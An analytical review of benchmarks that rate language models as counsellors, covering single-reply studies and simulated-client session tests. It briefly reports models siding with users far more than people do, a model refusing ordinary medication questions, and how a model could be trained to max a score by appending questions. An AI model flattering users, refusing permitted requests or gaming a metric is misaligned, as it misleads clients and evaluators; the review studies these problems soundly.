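The best-known study of rated replies, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. John Ayers and colleagues compared each of 195 answers by physicians on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, with an answer from ChatGPT. Licensed health professionals rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. However, the news site Quartz points out that the chatbot's median answer was 211 words long and the physicians' was 52.

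The result has little bearing on therapists because the physicians were answering strangers on a forum in the time left after seeing their own patients. Their replies also set a low standard, since ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time, and a later version of that model came last of 20 on a mental health benchmark published in 2026.

A 2025 study in *PLOS Mental Health* made a fairer comparison by having thirteen licensed therapists write answers for the study. The therapists and ChatGPT-4 each responded to written scenarios from couple therapy, and 830 people rated the answers and guessed who had written them. According to Quartz, the raters couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and they gave the model higher scores for warmth and connection. But the raters weren't the people in the scenarios, and they couldn't see what either partner would have said next.

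The Hannover study gave trainees and models ten scenes, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult therapeutic task. For each scene, they described what the patient was probably thinking and feeling, outlined how they would continue the therapy, and wrote a reply. Two licensed psychotherapists rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Before the workshop, the models averaged 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. That difference fell just short of the study's corrected threshold for significance, but a smaller difference after the workshop met it. The models were also significantly better at anticipating the patient's emotions, scoring 4.69 against the trainees' 3.36.

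The trainees, however, took the test with pen and paper. They had 90 minutes for the 20 multiple-choice and 30 open questions, which left at most three minutes for each open question. A sentence or two handwritten by a tired trainee is a poor sample of what they would say to a patient.

### CounselBench

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough studies of single replies. It used 100 questions that people had posted on CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous questions. There were five questions on each of 20 topics, such as depression, parenting, grief and domestic violence. Three models answered each question: GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had also tried models trained specifically for medicine and mental health, but these did badly in a pilot.

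The human answer was the one with the most upvotes on CounselChat, a forum where every therapist has a verified public profile. All the posts date from before 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have written any of them.

Li and colleagues recruited 100 mental health professionals through the freelancing site Upwork. More than 70% were licensed practitioners, according to *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, an article from the USC Viterbi School of Engineering. Each professional rated the four answers to each of five questions, in random order, without being told that language models had written some of them. Each answer received five ratings, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. The median rater spent 82 minutes on the task, or about four minutes per answer, and wrote more than 500 words of explanation.

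| Who answered | Overall (1 to 5) | Empathy (1 to 5) | Specificity (1 to 5) | Factual consistency (1 to 4) | Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | Contained medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

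Specificity is how closely an answer fits the person's circumstances. Toxicity includes dismissive and stigmatising language as well as outright harm. "Medical advice" means diagnostic or therapeutic guidance that, in the rater's view, only a licensed professional should give after assessing the person. Raters flagged such advice in one in seven of Llama's answers, and slightly more often in answers written by licensed therapists. Li and colleagues present it as the models' most notable safety problem, but a professional who gives a stranger specific advice from one paragraph of text is taking a similar risk.

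The raters agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. But raters agree more easily when one of the four answers is clearly the best, so they might agree less about four answers from the leading models of 2026.

The last row of the table suggests that a person who types such a question into a good model will get an answer that professionals prefer to the most popular one on the forum. This is a useful finding about written advice, but it doesn't show that Llama 3.3 is a better therapist than the therapists. They were volunteering informal posts for a public forum, nobody had asked them to satisfy six criteria, and the upvotes came from passing readers. The comparison also doesn't show how the same therapists would compare in a session.

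The second part of CounselBench tests for specific faults rather than average quality. Ten professionals wrote 120 new questions, each designed to provoke a kind of failure seen in the first part. Nine models answered every question, and professionals checked each of the 1,080 answers for the failure its question targeted. Each model had its own consistent pattern of failures. These patterns may be more useful than an overall average to a health service choosing between models, because they indicate what to guard against.

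The use of professional raters also matters because LLM judges, scoring the same answers, overrated the models and overlooked safety problems.

### A high average can hide what matters

With newer models, ratings often bunch near the top of the scale. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer 500 messages from counselling datasets. Two raters with psychiatric training scored all 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on six attributes. The overall average was 4.29. Safety averaged 4.89 and interpretation 4.85, so scores on these two attributes could barely separate the models. GPT-4o had the highest overall average (4.70), and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model from Alibaba, had the lowest (3.60).

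Badawi and colleagues conclude that the models have a "cognitive-affective gap", meaning that they give sound information but are less reliable emotionally. The study's averages don't really support this. The three attributes classed as cognitive support (guidance, informativeness and safety) average 4.27, while the three affective ones (empathy, helpfulness and interpretation) average 4.31. Guidance, a cognitive attribute, scored lowest of all at 3.80, and replies varied about as much in guidance as in empathy. Empathy did score well below safety, but so did almost every other attribute.

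A reply can also score perfectly for empathy and still fail the client. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* scored models' replies to prompts from people in crisis. ChatGPT got a perfect 1.0 for expressing empathy or concern, yet ranked near the bottom overall. It explicitly acknowledged the danger in fewer than half of its responses, whereas Claude did so every time.

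### Do raters reward length and agreement?

Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage in the Ayers study to length. A longer answer has room to acknowledge the person's feelings, cover several possibilities and end kindly, and a reader may take the effort as a sign of care. The fourfold difference in length makes this explanation plausible, but it does not separate the effect of length from the effect of what the extra words said, which may have included expressions of empathy.

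Later results suggest that length alone doesn't explain the ratings. Badawi and colleagues limited all nine models to 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 words, and their average scores still differed by more than a point, though replies could still vary in length within that limit. In CounselBench, Gemini scored 2.76 for empathy and the forum therapists 2.72, so professionals don't always find a chatbot's replies more caring. On the five-point scales, they also gave Llama its highest mark for specificity, which padding would tend to lower.

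High ratings may also reflect agreement with the user, which is harder to rule out. Quartz reports that Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when the user described doing something dishonest or harmful. A single agreeable answer made people more certain that they were right and less willing to admit their own part in a quarrel. Raters who hear only one side of a story may well mistake such an answer for understanding. This is a particular risk in couple therapy, where siding with the person who is writing can harm the absent partner.

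None of CounselBench's six dimensions directly penalises agreeing too readily, but an answer that challenges the client could lose marks for empathy, and a rater who finds it dismissive would also mark it as more toxic. Justified bluntness may explain some of the therapists' poor scores, but probably not most, since professionals also gave the therapists' answers the lowest marks for factual consistency. A cleaner experiment would give therapists and models the same word limit and include messages from people who need to hear something unwelcome. Raters would have to know in advance which messages those were.

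### Scoring exploration within one reply

Neither CounselBench's dimensions nor Badawi and colleagues' six attributes cover asking the client questions. Badawi and colleagues also instructed each model to act as a licensed psychiatrist and "offer clear guidance", so a reply consisting of one good question would have gone against the instructions.

EPITOME, a scheme that Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for replies on online peer-support forums, does give credit for asking questions. It scores three parts of empathy from 0 to 2 each. *Emotional reactions* express warmth or concern, *interpretations* convey an understanding of what the person is going through, and *explorations* ask about experiences that the person has not described. For explorations, a reply scores 0 if it asks no such question, 1 if it asks a generic one, and 2 if it asks one that names a specific feeling or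 experience. Chen and colleagues later used these three levels for therapists' turns.

If a man missed his alarm and thinks his whole day is written off, a reply that sympathises and suggests ringing his manager would score well on emotional reaction but get 0 for exploration. Adding "What happened?" would raise the exploration score to 1, and asking "When you saw the time, did it feel like proof that things are out of your hands?" would get 2. Scoring the three parts separately has an advantage over a single empathy rating, which would hide whether a warm reply also invites the person to say more.

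But the reply scores a 2 for inviting him to say more, whatever he then says. He might answer "I suppose so, it's always like this" and begin to describe the belief that he can't control his life. He might also type "no, I was just tired", or agree out of politeness, as many clients do when a therapist's comment is wrong. Even in the real sessions that Chen and colleagues analysed, clients disclosed only slightly more after an exploratory turn, so the score for asking is a poor guide to how much a client will reveal.

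A developer could also easily train a model to get the maximum score every time by ending each reply with a specific question, even after 200 words of advice. A client would probably respond to the advice rather than the question. EPITOME doesn't record where the question comes, whether it is the right one, or whether the model uses the answer.

The scheme is more useful for comparing groups of replies. Badawi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gabriel and colleagues that used EPITOME and the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code to compare GPT-4 with human peers answering posts on Reddit. GPT-4 scored higher on empathy and was 48% better at encouraging positive changes in behaviour. But replies to Black posters showed 2% to 13% less empathy than replies to a control group. Such a gap matters whether or not the scores predict recovery.

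### Scores from weighted criteria

All the schemes above apply the same scale to every reply. HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical benchmark from 2025, instead has separate criteria for each conversation. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria and was built with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. An LLM judge then checks the reply against each criterion separately. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. The model's score is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

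The weights can decide which reply scores higher. Suppose the criteria for the missed-alarm message give 5 points for acknowledging his frustration, 3 for suggesting a manageable next step, and 7 for asking what the morning meant to him before advising him. The warm reply with its practical suggestion earns 8 of 15 points, or 0.53. A reply that acknowledges his frustration and asks the question, but gives no advice, earns 12 of 15, or 0.80. If whoever wrote the criteria thought the question mattered less and gave it only 2 points, the same replies would score 0.80 and 0.70.

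*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) picked out the conversations about mental health. A language model screened all 5,000 conversations, three licensed clinicians reviewed the candidates, and the final set contained the 610 that at least two clinicians considered relevant. The researchers then tested 20 models and averaged the verdicts of three LLM judges from different companies. They also report results for 119 conversations that OpenAI had classed as hard.

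| Model | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.408 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.351 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.578 | 0.318 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.568 | 0.310 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.512 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.000 |

The first five are statistically tied. Progress since GPT-3.5 is obvious but less clear among recent models. Kimi K3 scored 0.059 below its predecessor K2.6, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.029 below Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored marginally below GPT-5.5, although all three model lines had improved on general benchmarks. Flathers and colleagues infer that mental health conversation doesn't automatically improve with general ability. The lower scores could also reflect differences in how the newer models write, since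 most criteria reward something the reply contains and a shorter reply is likely to meet fewer of them.

Refusals also had a small effect. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty reply to 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patients. Excluding these conversations would raise its score to 0.631, nominally the highest.

Those refusals also show that this benchmark is far from counselling. The largest category is mental health during pregnancy and after birth, with 112 conversations. Another 69 are about psychiatric medication, 43 about sleep, and only 19 about suicide or self-harm. In many of these, the person presumably wants information, and a model does well by giving it accurately. Models' scores on the mental health subset also track their scores on HealthBench as a whole. With the same judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the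 subset, against a published 0.48 on the full benchmark. If the subset measured a distinct counselling skill, at least some models would probably do much better or worse on it than on medicine in general.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a mental health benchmark, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as an open resource developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The company says it created the benchmark because most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria, whereas people also bring chatbots everyday stress, difficult relationships and worries about someone they care for. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief in Chinese, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and that the experts came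 from 22 countries.

If these figures are right, MentalHealthBench has a little over four criteria per conversation, compared with almost ten in HealthBench. Each criterion then has a larger effect on the score, as does the experts' choice of what to reward. Such criteria can reward asking before advising, and HealthBench already labels some of its items "context-seeking". In medicine, though, the missing context is often a fact, such as a dose or a date, that the user can supply at once. A MentalHealthBench score measures exploration only to the extent that its criteria reward questions about what the person thinks and feels, and give those questions enough weight relative to good advice.

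OpenAI has begun to use MentalHealthBench on its own models, listing it among the health evaluations in its October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The report also includes a separate set of "dynamic" mental health benchmarks, in which simulated users respond to the model and try to make it fail.

### When one answer is all there is

*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* makes the usual objection to tests of single replies, that they overlook the extended, adaptive nature of counselling. Li and colleagues respond that much real support consists of one answer. Public forums, messages to a clinic and some digital mental health services mostly work this way, with little follow-up, and many of their users can't get full therapy or don't feel ready for it. A careless answer in these settings can do immediate harm.

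This is a good defence of CounselBench as a test of written advice, but a weaker defence of testing chatbots on single replies, because a chatbot's user can always write back. Although some people ask one question and leave, Flathers and colleagues think most real use is probably open-ended conversation over several turns.

The right reply to a message can also depend on whether the conversation will continue. On a forum, answering the man with the missed alarm with only a question would be nearly useless, since he might never return to answer it. Some sympathy and one practical suggestion are about the best reply possible there. In a chat, he can answer right away, so the question might be the better reply. Most rating instructions don't specify which situation to assume, so a rater who sees only the message and the reply has to guess.

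## Whole sessions with simulated clients

A benchmark that runs a whole session removes this guesswork because the client can answer. If the model asks the man with the missed alarm what the morning meant to him, he replies, and the judge sees what the model does with the reply. Since 2024, researchers have built several such benchmarks, which mostly follow the same procedure but differ in where the clients come from, how far the client steers the conversation, and what earns points.

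### From a client profile to a score

Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in the most detail in *MindEval*. Most of them work at Sword Health, a company that develops its own mental health models.

To create MindEval's simulated clients, software draws attributes such as age, job, living situation and severity of depression from a large pool, with rules against impossible combinations (a single client can't live with a spouse). OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat then turns each set of attributes into a four-paragraph life story that ends with the reason the person is seeking help now. Without these stories, the simulated clients kept bringing up the same few stock events. MindEval has 50 clients, about half of them with severe symptoms.

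Next, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the client in a conversation with the model under test. It is given the full profile, told to write short messages, and allowed to disagree or change the subject. The model under test gets a brief summary of the client but not the life story or the scoring criteria. The client opens with "Hello", and each side then writes ten messages. Conversations of this length took about 20 minutes when people played the clients.

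A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The final score is the mean of the five, averaged over all 50 conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 3.83 overall, with averages of 3.79 for clinical competence, 4.58 for ethical conduct, 3.62 for understanding and adapting to the client, 4.03 for the relationship, and 3.11 for avoiding the bad habits of chatbots.

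Every model is tested on the same 50 simulated clients, but each conversation is new, so a developer can't simply train a model on the right answers. One drawback is that the marks are averaged, so Gemini's good marks for ethics offset its poor ones for communication.

### ClientCAST and CACTUS

Two projects from 2024 established most of the methods for testing LLM therapists in whole sessions with simulated clients. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ClientCAST, which models its clients on people in real recordings. The team used transcripts of 300 counselling sessions from YouTube and Vimeo, 213 rated high quality and 87 low quality by the standards of motivational interviewing. A language model extracted a profile of the client from each transcript, including their problem, which of 61 symptoms they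 showed, and traits such as resistance to the therapist. The simulated client then had a session with the LLM therapist being tested and filled in five questionnaires about the session's outcome, the alliance with the therapist and the client's feelings.

The therapists were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8×7B, all long since replaced. For comparison, simulated clients filled in the same questionnaires about the original human sessions, as though they had just attended them. The models did about as well as the human therapists on alliance and slightly worse than the good human therapists on outcome. The simulated clients rated sessions with the models as less positive and less smooth than good human sessions, but better than poor ones. The models used between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many emotion words as the human therapists and often used phrases like "That is really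 tough". Therapists in the good sessions more often helped clients explore what was troubling them and used words such as "what" and "if".

The other project came from Yonsei University in South Korea. In *Cactus*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write more than 31,000 CBT sessions as training data and built a benchmark, CounselingEval, to test the models trained on them. The benchmark has 450 client records, each with an intake form, an opening line and a positive, neutral or negative attitude to counselling. An LLM judge scores six items from the CTRS, the same six that Kim and colleagues used later. Two of them, guided discovery and focusing on key thoughts, are the scale's items for exploration.

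Lee and colleagues' model, a version of Llama 3 called CAMEL, scored 4.40 out of 6 for guided discovery. GPT-3.5 Turbo with an ordinary prompt scored 3.29, and Llama 3 trained on a different counselling dataset scored 2.90. Scores for focus hardly varied, with every model between 3.86 and 4.17. The models may all have missed the most central thought, an error that would earn a 4, or the judge may have been unable to identify that thought from the transcript and defaulted to a score near 4.

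CAMEL also had an advantage because Lee and colleagues selected its training data for the qualities that the benchmark rewards. They discarded every session that averaged below 5 on the same six items. CAMEL scored 5.97 out of 6 for interpersonal effectiveness. A near-perfect score for a small model from 2024 is better evidence of the scale's low ceiling than of the model's skill. *TherapyGym* (2026) also applies CTRS items to simulated sessions but includes two that CounselingEval leaves out, setting an agenda and assigning homework. All the models it tested did badly on both, though each had only five messages to do them.

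### How a simulated client gets better

In many benchmarks, researchers also report that clients felt better after the session. They usually measure this with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a list of ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions that people rate by strength, normally from 1 to 5. They collect ratings before and after the session and report the difference as the effect of the counselling.

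The source of the ratings varies by paper. In *MAGneT* (2025), GPT-4o rather than the simulated client rates the client's emotions, first from the intake form alone and then from the form and the transcript. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025), the simulated client rates its own mood after each of several sessions. *PsychEval* (2026) has a language model score a 90-item symptom checklist from the transcripts and counts a drop in the score over ten sessions as therapeutic improvement.

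MAGneT's method is biased towards showing improvement. The first rating is based only on an intake form, which describes what is wrong, so the rater will naturally record a miserable client. The second rating adds a polite conversation in which the therapist listens to the client, so even a mediocre session would probably raise the score.

The client's agreeableness adds to this. Developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable, and the models remain so when they play someone in distress. Lee and colleagues found their simulated clients "overly positive", with compliant replies such as "I am willing to try it." In ClientCAST, a session counted as over once the client started repeating something like "thank you". *PatientAct* (2026), which aims for more realistic clients, gives its judge a list of signs that a client is artificial. These include a client who resolves a core issue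 within a single session and a session that runs neatly from problem to insight to plan. When a model has just written a grateful ending to such a session and then has to say how the client feels, the answer consistent with that ending is relief.

Suppose a model plays the man with the missed alarm. The therapist sympathises and suggests ringing his manager. The model replies that this makes sense and he'll try it. On the questionnaire he is now less "upset" and more "determined", though his core belief hasn't changed. A real man might also feel better after the chat, but he would then have to call his manager.

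The PANAS results from CounselingEval seem to depend a lot on the client's script. Each cell gives the change in pleasant emotions, then the change in unpleasant ones.

| Therapist | Clients with a positive attitude | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.71 / −0.55 | +0.73 / −0.40 | +0.39 / −0.48 |
| Llama 3 trained on Psych8k | +0.74 / −0.34 | +0.58 / −0.30 | +0.54 / −0.43 |
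| CAMEL (Llama 3) | +1.17 / −0.49 | +0.94 / −0.41 | +0.65 / −0.10 |

All three therapists improved the mood of all three groups of clients. Pleasant emotions rose more in clients with a positive attitude than in those with a negative one, by 0.20 to 0.52 depending on the therapist. Within each group, the best and worst therapists differed by 0.26 to 0.46. The attitude researchers wrote into a client's profile therefore mattered about as much as the choice of therapist.

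CAMEL barely reduced the unpleasant emotions of negative clients, although it had the best score for guided discovery. It may have handled resistant clients badly or got them talking about something painful, and a mood score can't show which.

ClientCAST reports some evidence that this is a general problem. When simulated clients filled in questionnaires about the human sessions, their answers on outcome and alliance separated the good sessions from the poor ones, but their answers on how positive they felt did not. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that clients tend to feel less at ease in exploratory sessions, which the real sessions from Alexander Street also suggested.

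Simulated clients don't always improve. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, the client's mood hardly changed during the first session with most models, and improved steadily only with the researchers' own trained counsellor. So the scores can differ between therapists, at least with some simulated clients. But they measure how one language model completes a story about a client. This is clearest with PsychEval's symptom checklist. Real symptoms ease or worsen in the days between appointments, when people sleep, go to work and argue with their families, but nothing happens to a simulated client between sessions unless someone writes it.

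### MindEval: no model reaches 4

MindEval avoids this problem by scoring only the therapist. Its results are from November 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the top ones.

| Model | Average | Clinical competence | Ethics | Understanding and adapting | Relationship | Chatbot habits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 3.79 | 4.58 | 3.62 | 4.03 | 3.11 |
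| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 3.79 | 4.35 | 3.67 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 4.51 | 3.52 | 3.62 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 3.48 | 3.54 | 4.12 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.43 | 3.34 | 4.18 | 3.28 | 3.55 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.35 | 3.38 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.05 | 2.94 | 3.96 | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.52 |
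| GPT-oss 120B | 2.86 | 2.80 | 3.95 | 2.64 | 2.86 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 2.16 | 2.18 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

The scores alone don't support Pombal and colleagues' conclusion that even the best of these models are probably unsuitable for mental health work. In a companion article, *Inside MindEval*, Pombal explains that a score of 3 to 4 means acceptable with notable limitations, and that 5 to 6 should be rare because even good human therapists seldom meet every requirement. No human therapist took the test, and if experienced therapists typing in a chat window also averaged 3.8, the models' results would look good.

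Every model did worst on the last column of the table, which penalises stock phrases like "Thanks for sharing", constant hedging, long-windedness and invented details. Without a length limit, models wrote more than ten sentences per message on average. When Pombal and colleagues told them to stay under four sentences, the average score rose, although the best models' scores fell. Larger models didn't always score higher, since Google's Gemma 3 12B scored slightly above the 27B version.

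The psychologists who read some of the transcripts had more serious complaints. One wrote that the models kept clients in their comfort zone and avoided deeper emotional work, which teaches clients that discomfort is unsafe. Another thought that the models encouraged dependency by supplying all the solutions without asking clients for their own ideas. Young and Beck had the same objection to trainees who argue their patients out of a belief.

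Scores fell by up to 5% with clients who had severe symptoms. The drop was less than 0.2 points for any model in the table, but skill matters most with these clients. One psychologist described a model that offered four options to a severely depressed client with hardly any energy. Scores also dropped considerably on all five criteria when conversations ran to 40 messages instead of 20. The models may lose track as the conversation grows, but a longer transcript also contains more repetition for a judge to notice, and the model playing the client has to stay in role for longer. Whatever the cause, a 20-message score probably overstates the skill of a product that people use for hours.

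MindEval leaves out crises on purpose. An early version had a safety criterion, but the models either behaved safely every time or refused to take part, so the criterion didn't distinguish between them.

### CARE-Bench: good questions, little challenge

CARE-Bench's clients come from published case reports. Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology collected more than 1,500 Chinese counselling cases and reduced them to 500 profiles, from schoolchildren to people over 65. Ten psychologists chatted with the simulated clients and wrote about five rules for each to correct whatever seemed unrealistic. For instance, one client must first reject suggestions stubbornly and only later show how helpless he feels. Software checks every client message against the rules and rewrites any that break one.

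GPT-4o then scores the transcripts on the WAI, the Barrett-Lennard empathy scale and the Counselor Competencies Scale, which supervisors use to assess trainee counsellors' skills. The table shows the average score for each scale and for two of the four groups of skills.

| Model | Alliance (1 to 5) | Empathy (−3 to +3) | Skills (1 to 5) | Probing | Facilitating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.96 | 2.10 | 4.39 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
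| GPT-4o | 3.62 | 1.59 | 3.81 | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.59 | 1.70 | 3.78 | 4.07 | 3.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.51 | 1.63 | 3.72 | 4.01 | 3.39 |
| CPsyCounX | 3.51 | 1.68 | 3.52 | 3.91 | 3.15 |
| MeChat | 3.26 | 1.44 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 2.94 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, ranked first on every measure. In its reasoning, it identifies the client's distorted thoughts before it answers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps in counselling. This finding may not generalise, because the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored well below the non-reasoning version on MindEval.

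Every model scored higher for probing than for facilitating change. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of confrontation, which in counselling means pointing out a contradiction so that the client can look at it. When clients contradicted themselves or avoided a subject, most models kept the conversation pleasant. The man with the missed alarm might say that his job is the one thing holding him together and, two messages later, that he called in sick and got drunk. A therapist could point out the contradiction and ask what he makes of it, but a model that sympathises with each statement in turn leaves it unexplored. Counting questions would not reveal this failure, since the model may have asked very good ones to draw out both statements.

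Wang and colleagues also describe affective empathy, or feeling what the client feels, as a weakness common to all the models, but the figures barely support this. It averaged 1.61 across the six models, while two of the other three parts of the empathy scale averaged 1.64 and 1.68. The gap between probing (4.10) and facilitating change (3.43) is much larger.

The results also depended on the client. Models did worse with clients who were closed to new experiences, undisciplined, disagreeable or emotionally unstable, and with young children and men. The psychologists who read the weak sessions found that models pushed tasks on clients who felt helpless and kept telling agitated ones to calm down. Most of these weaknesses would not have shown up in a benchmark with only pleasant, motivated clients.

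### PsychePass: scripted clients and a tournament

MindEval's clients can take the conversation anywhere, so a session may never reach a subject that tests the therapist. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) have the client follow a script instead. Each of their 100 clients goes through five stages over about 44 turns, from building an alliance to saying goodbye, and at set points says something designed to test a particular skill. A client might say he wishes he could talk face to face with his father, who has died. The therapist could then use the empty-chair technique, in which the client speaks to an absent person as though they were sitting opposite. Another client tests the therapist's memory by asking about an earlier conflict with a brother. Sometimes the client offers no direction for several turns, to test whether the therapist moves the session forward.

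A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, compares two models' sessions with the same client and picks a winner for each of 12 competencies, including empathy, reframing, handling trauma, crisis response, ethics and memory. It compares sessions instead of marking each one separately, which prevents the marks from bunching together. Twelve models competed over four rounds, in which models with similar records met each other. Each round had six matches, each match covered 100 clients, and the judge assessed every match twice. That came to 4,800 comparisons and 57,600 verdicts, one for each competency in each comparison.

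The verdicts determine each model's Elo rating, a type of score also used to rank chess players. GPT-5.2 came first with 143, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (138) and Claude Opus 4.5 (134). Next came three open models, Qwen3 235B (126), GLM-4.6 (114) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (104). The bottom six models had all been specially trained in psychology, and their ratings ranged from 90 for PsyLLM to 44 for EmoLLM.

These ratings are better for ranking models than for judging the distance between them. According to the formula in the paper, the chance that model A beats model B is

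P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)).

GPT-5.2's 5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro would give it a 50.7% chance of winning a contest between them, and its 99-point lead over EmoLLM would give it only a 64% chance. Yet GPT-5.2 won 82% of its contests and EmoLLM won under 5%, so the true gap between the top and bottom models must be far wider than the ratings imply. A model can also win a contest in which both sessions are poor. No human therapist took part in this tournament either.

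Specialised models did badly in PsychePass and CARE-Bench, but CAMEL, which is also specialised, scored higher than the models it was compared with in CounselingEval. Much of this difference is due to the comparison models. CounselingEval compared CAMEL with other small models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas PsychePass compared small specialised models with the largest general ones. The choice of criteria also affects the rankings. PsyLLM came seventh overall in PsychePass and GPT-5.2 came first, but PsyLLM had the higher empathy rating (139 to 131), so a benchmark that scored only empathy would have ranked it above GPT-5.2.

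The script is less suited to measuring exploration because the client brings up the dead father on schedule, so the therapist doesn't have to find out about him. Chen, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that real therapists often guide the session themselves and that their design may provide little evidence about this. It is a better test of how a model responds to a subject the client raises than of whether the model can get the client to raise one.

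### Training a model on the scores

PsychePass also used its verdicts to train an LLM therapist. The researchers first trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies the judge would prefer. The therapist, a small model called Qwen3 8B, then wrote several replies to each client message, and the reward model scored them. Training made each reply more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three replies scored 1, 2 and 3, the therapist would learn to write more like the third and less like the first.

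The trained model then counselled 100 new simulated clients. It beat the original model in 59.5% of comparisons, lost in 26% and tied in the rest. Training raised its win rate for empathy from 31% to 82%, but made it worse at crisis response, suggestions and ethics. Chen, Wan and colleagues explain that general models learn to follow safety rules and give direct advice, and that training for counselling may weaken these habits. They say the trained model is still effective for therapy.

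That gives too little weight to crises. A developer who looked only at the overall result would have released a warmer model that was less safe with a suicidal client. The gains also need some caution, because the same framework supplied both the training signal and the test. Testing on new clients rules out memorised conversations, but the model may still have learned what this kind of judge scores highly.

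### What the benchmarks count

CareBench-CBT does compare models with human counsellors. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* reports that 18 models performed well below the counsellors in extended dialogue. The models' high scores on public exam questions also dropped when experts reworded the questions, which suggests that the models had partly memorised them. Giving a model a running summary of the conversation made its sessions more coherent, so at least some of the weakness comes from difficulty keeping track of a long conversation. This is consistent with the lower scores for longer sessions in MindEval.

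| Benchmark | Models tested | What it measures | What it omits | Does exploration count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClientCAST | 4, up to early 2024 | The simulated client's view of the outcome, the alliance and its own feelings | The therapist's technique | Indirectly, through how deep the session felt |
| CounselingEval (CACTUS) | GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 2 and 3 | Six CTRS items and change in mood | Agenda, feedback, pacing and homework | Yes, as guided discovery and focus |
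| MindEval | 12, up to late 2025 | Competence, ethics, responsiveness, relationship and chatbot habits | Crises and a human comparison | Not separately |
| CARE-Bench | 6, up to early 2025 | Alliance, empathy and counselling skills | Change in the client and a human comparison | Partly, as probing and confrontation |
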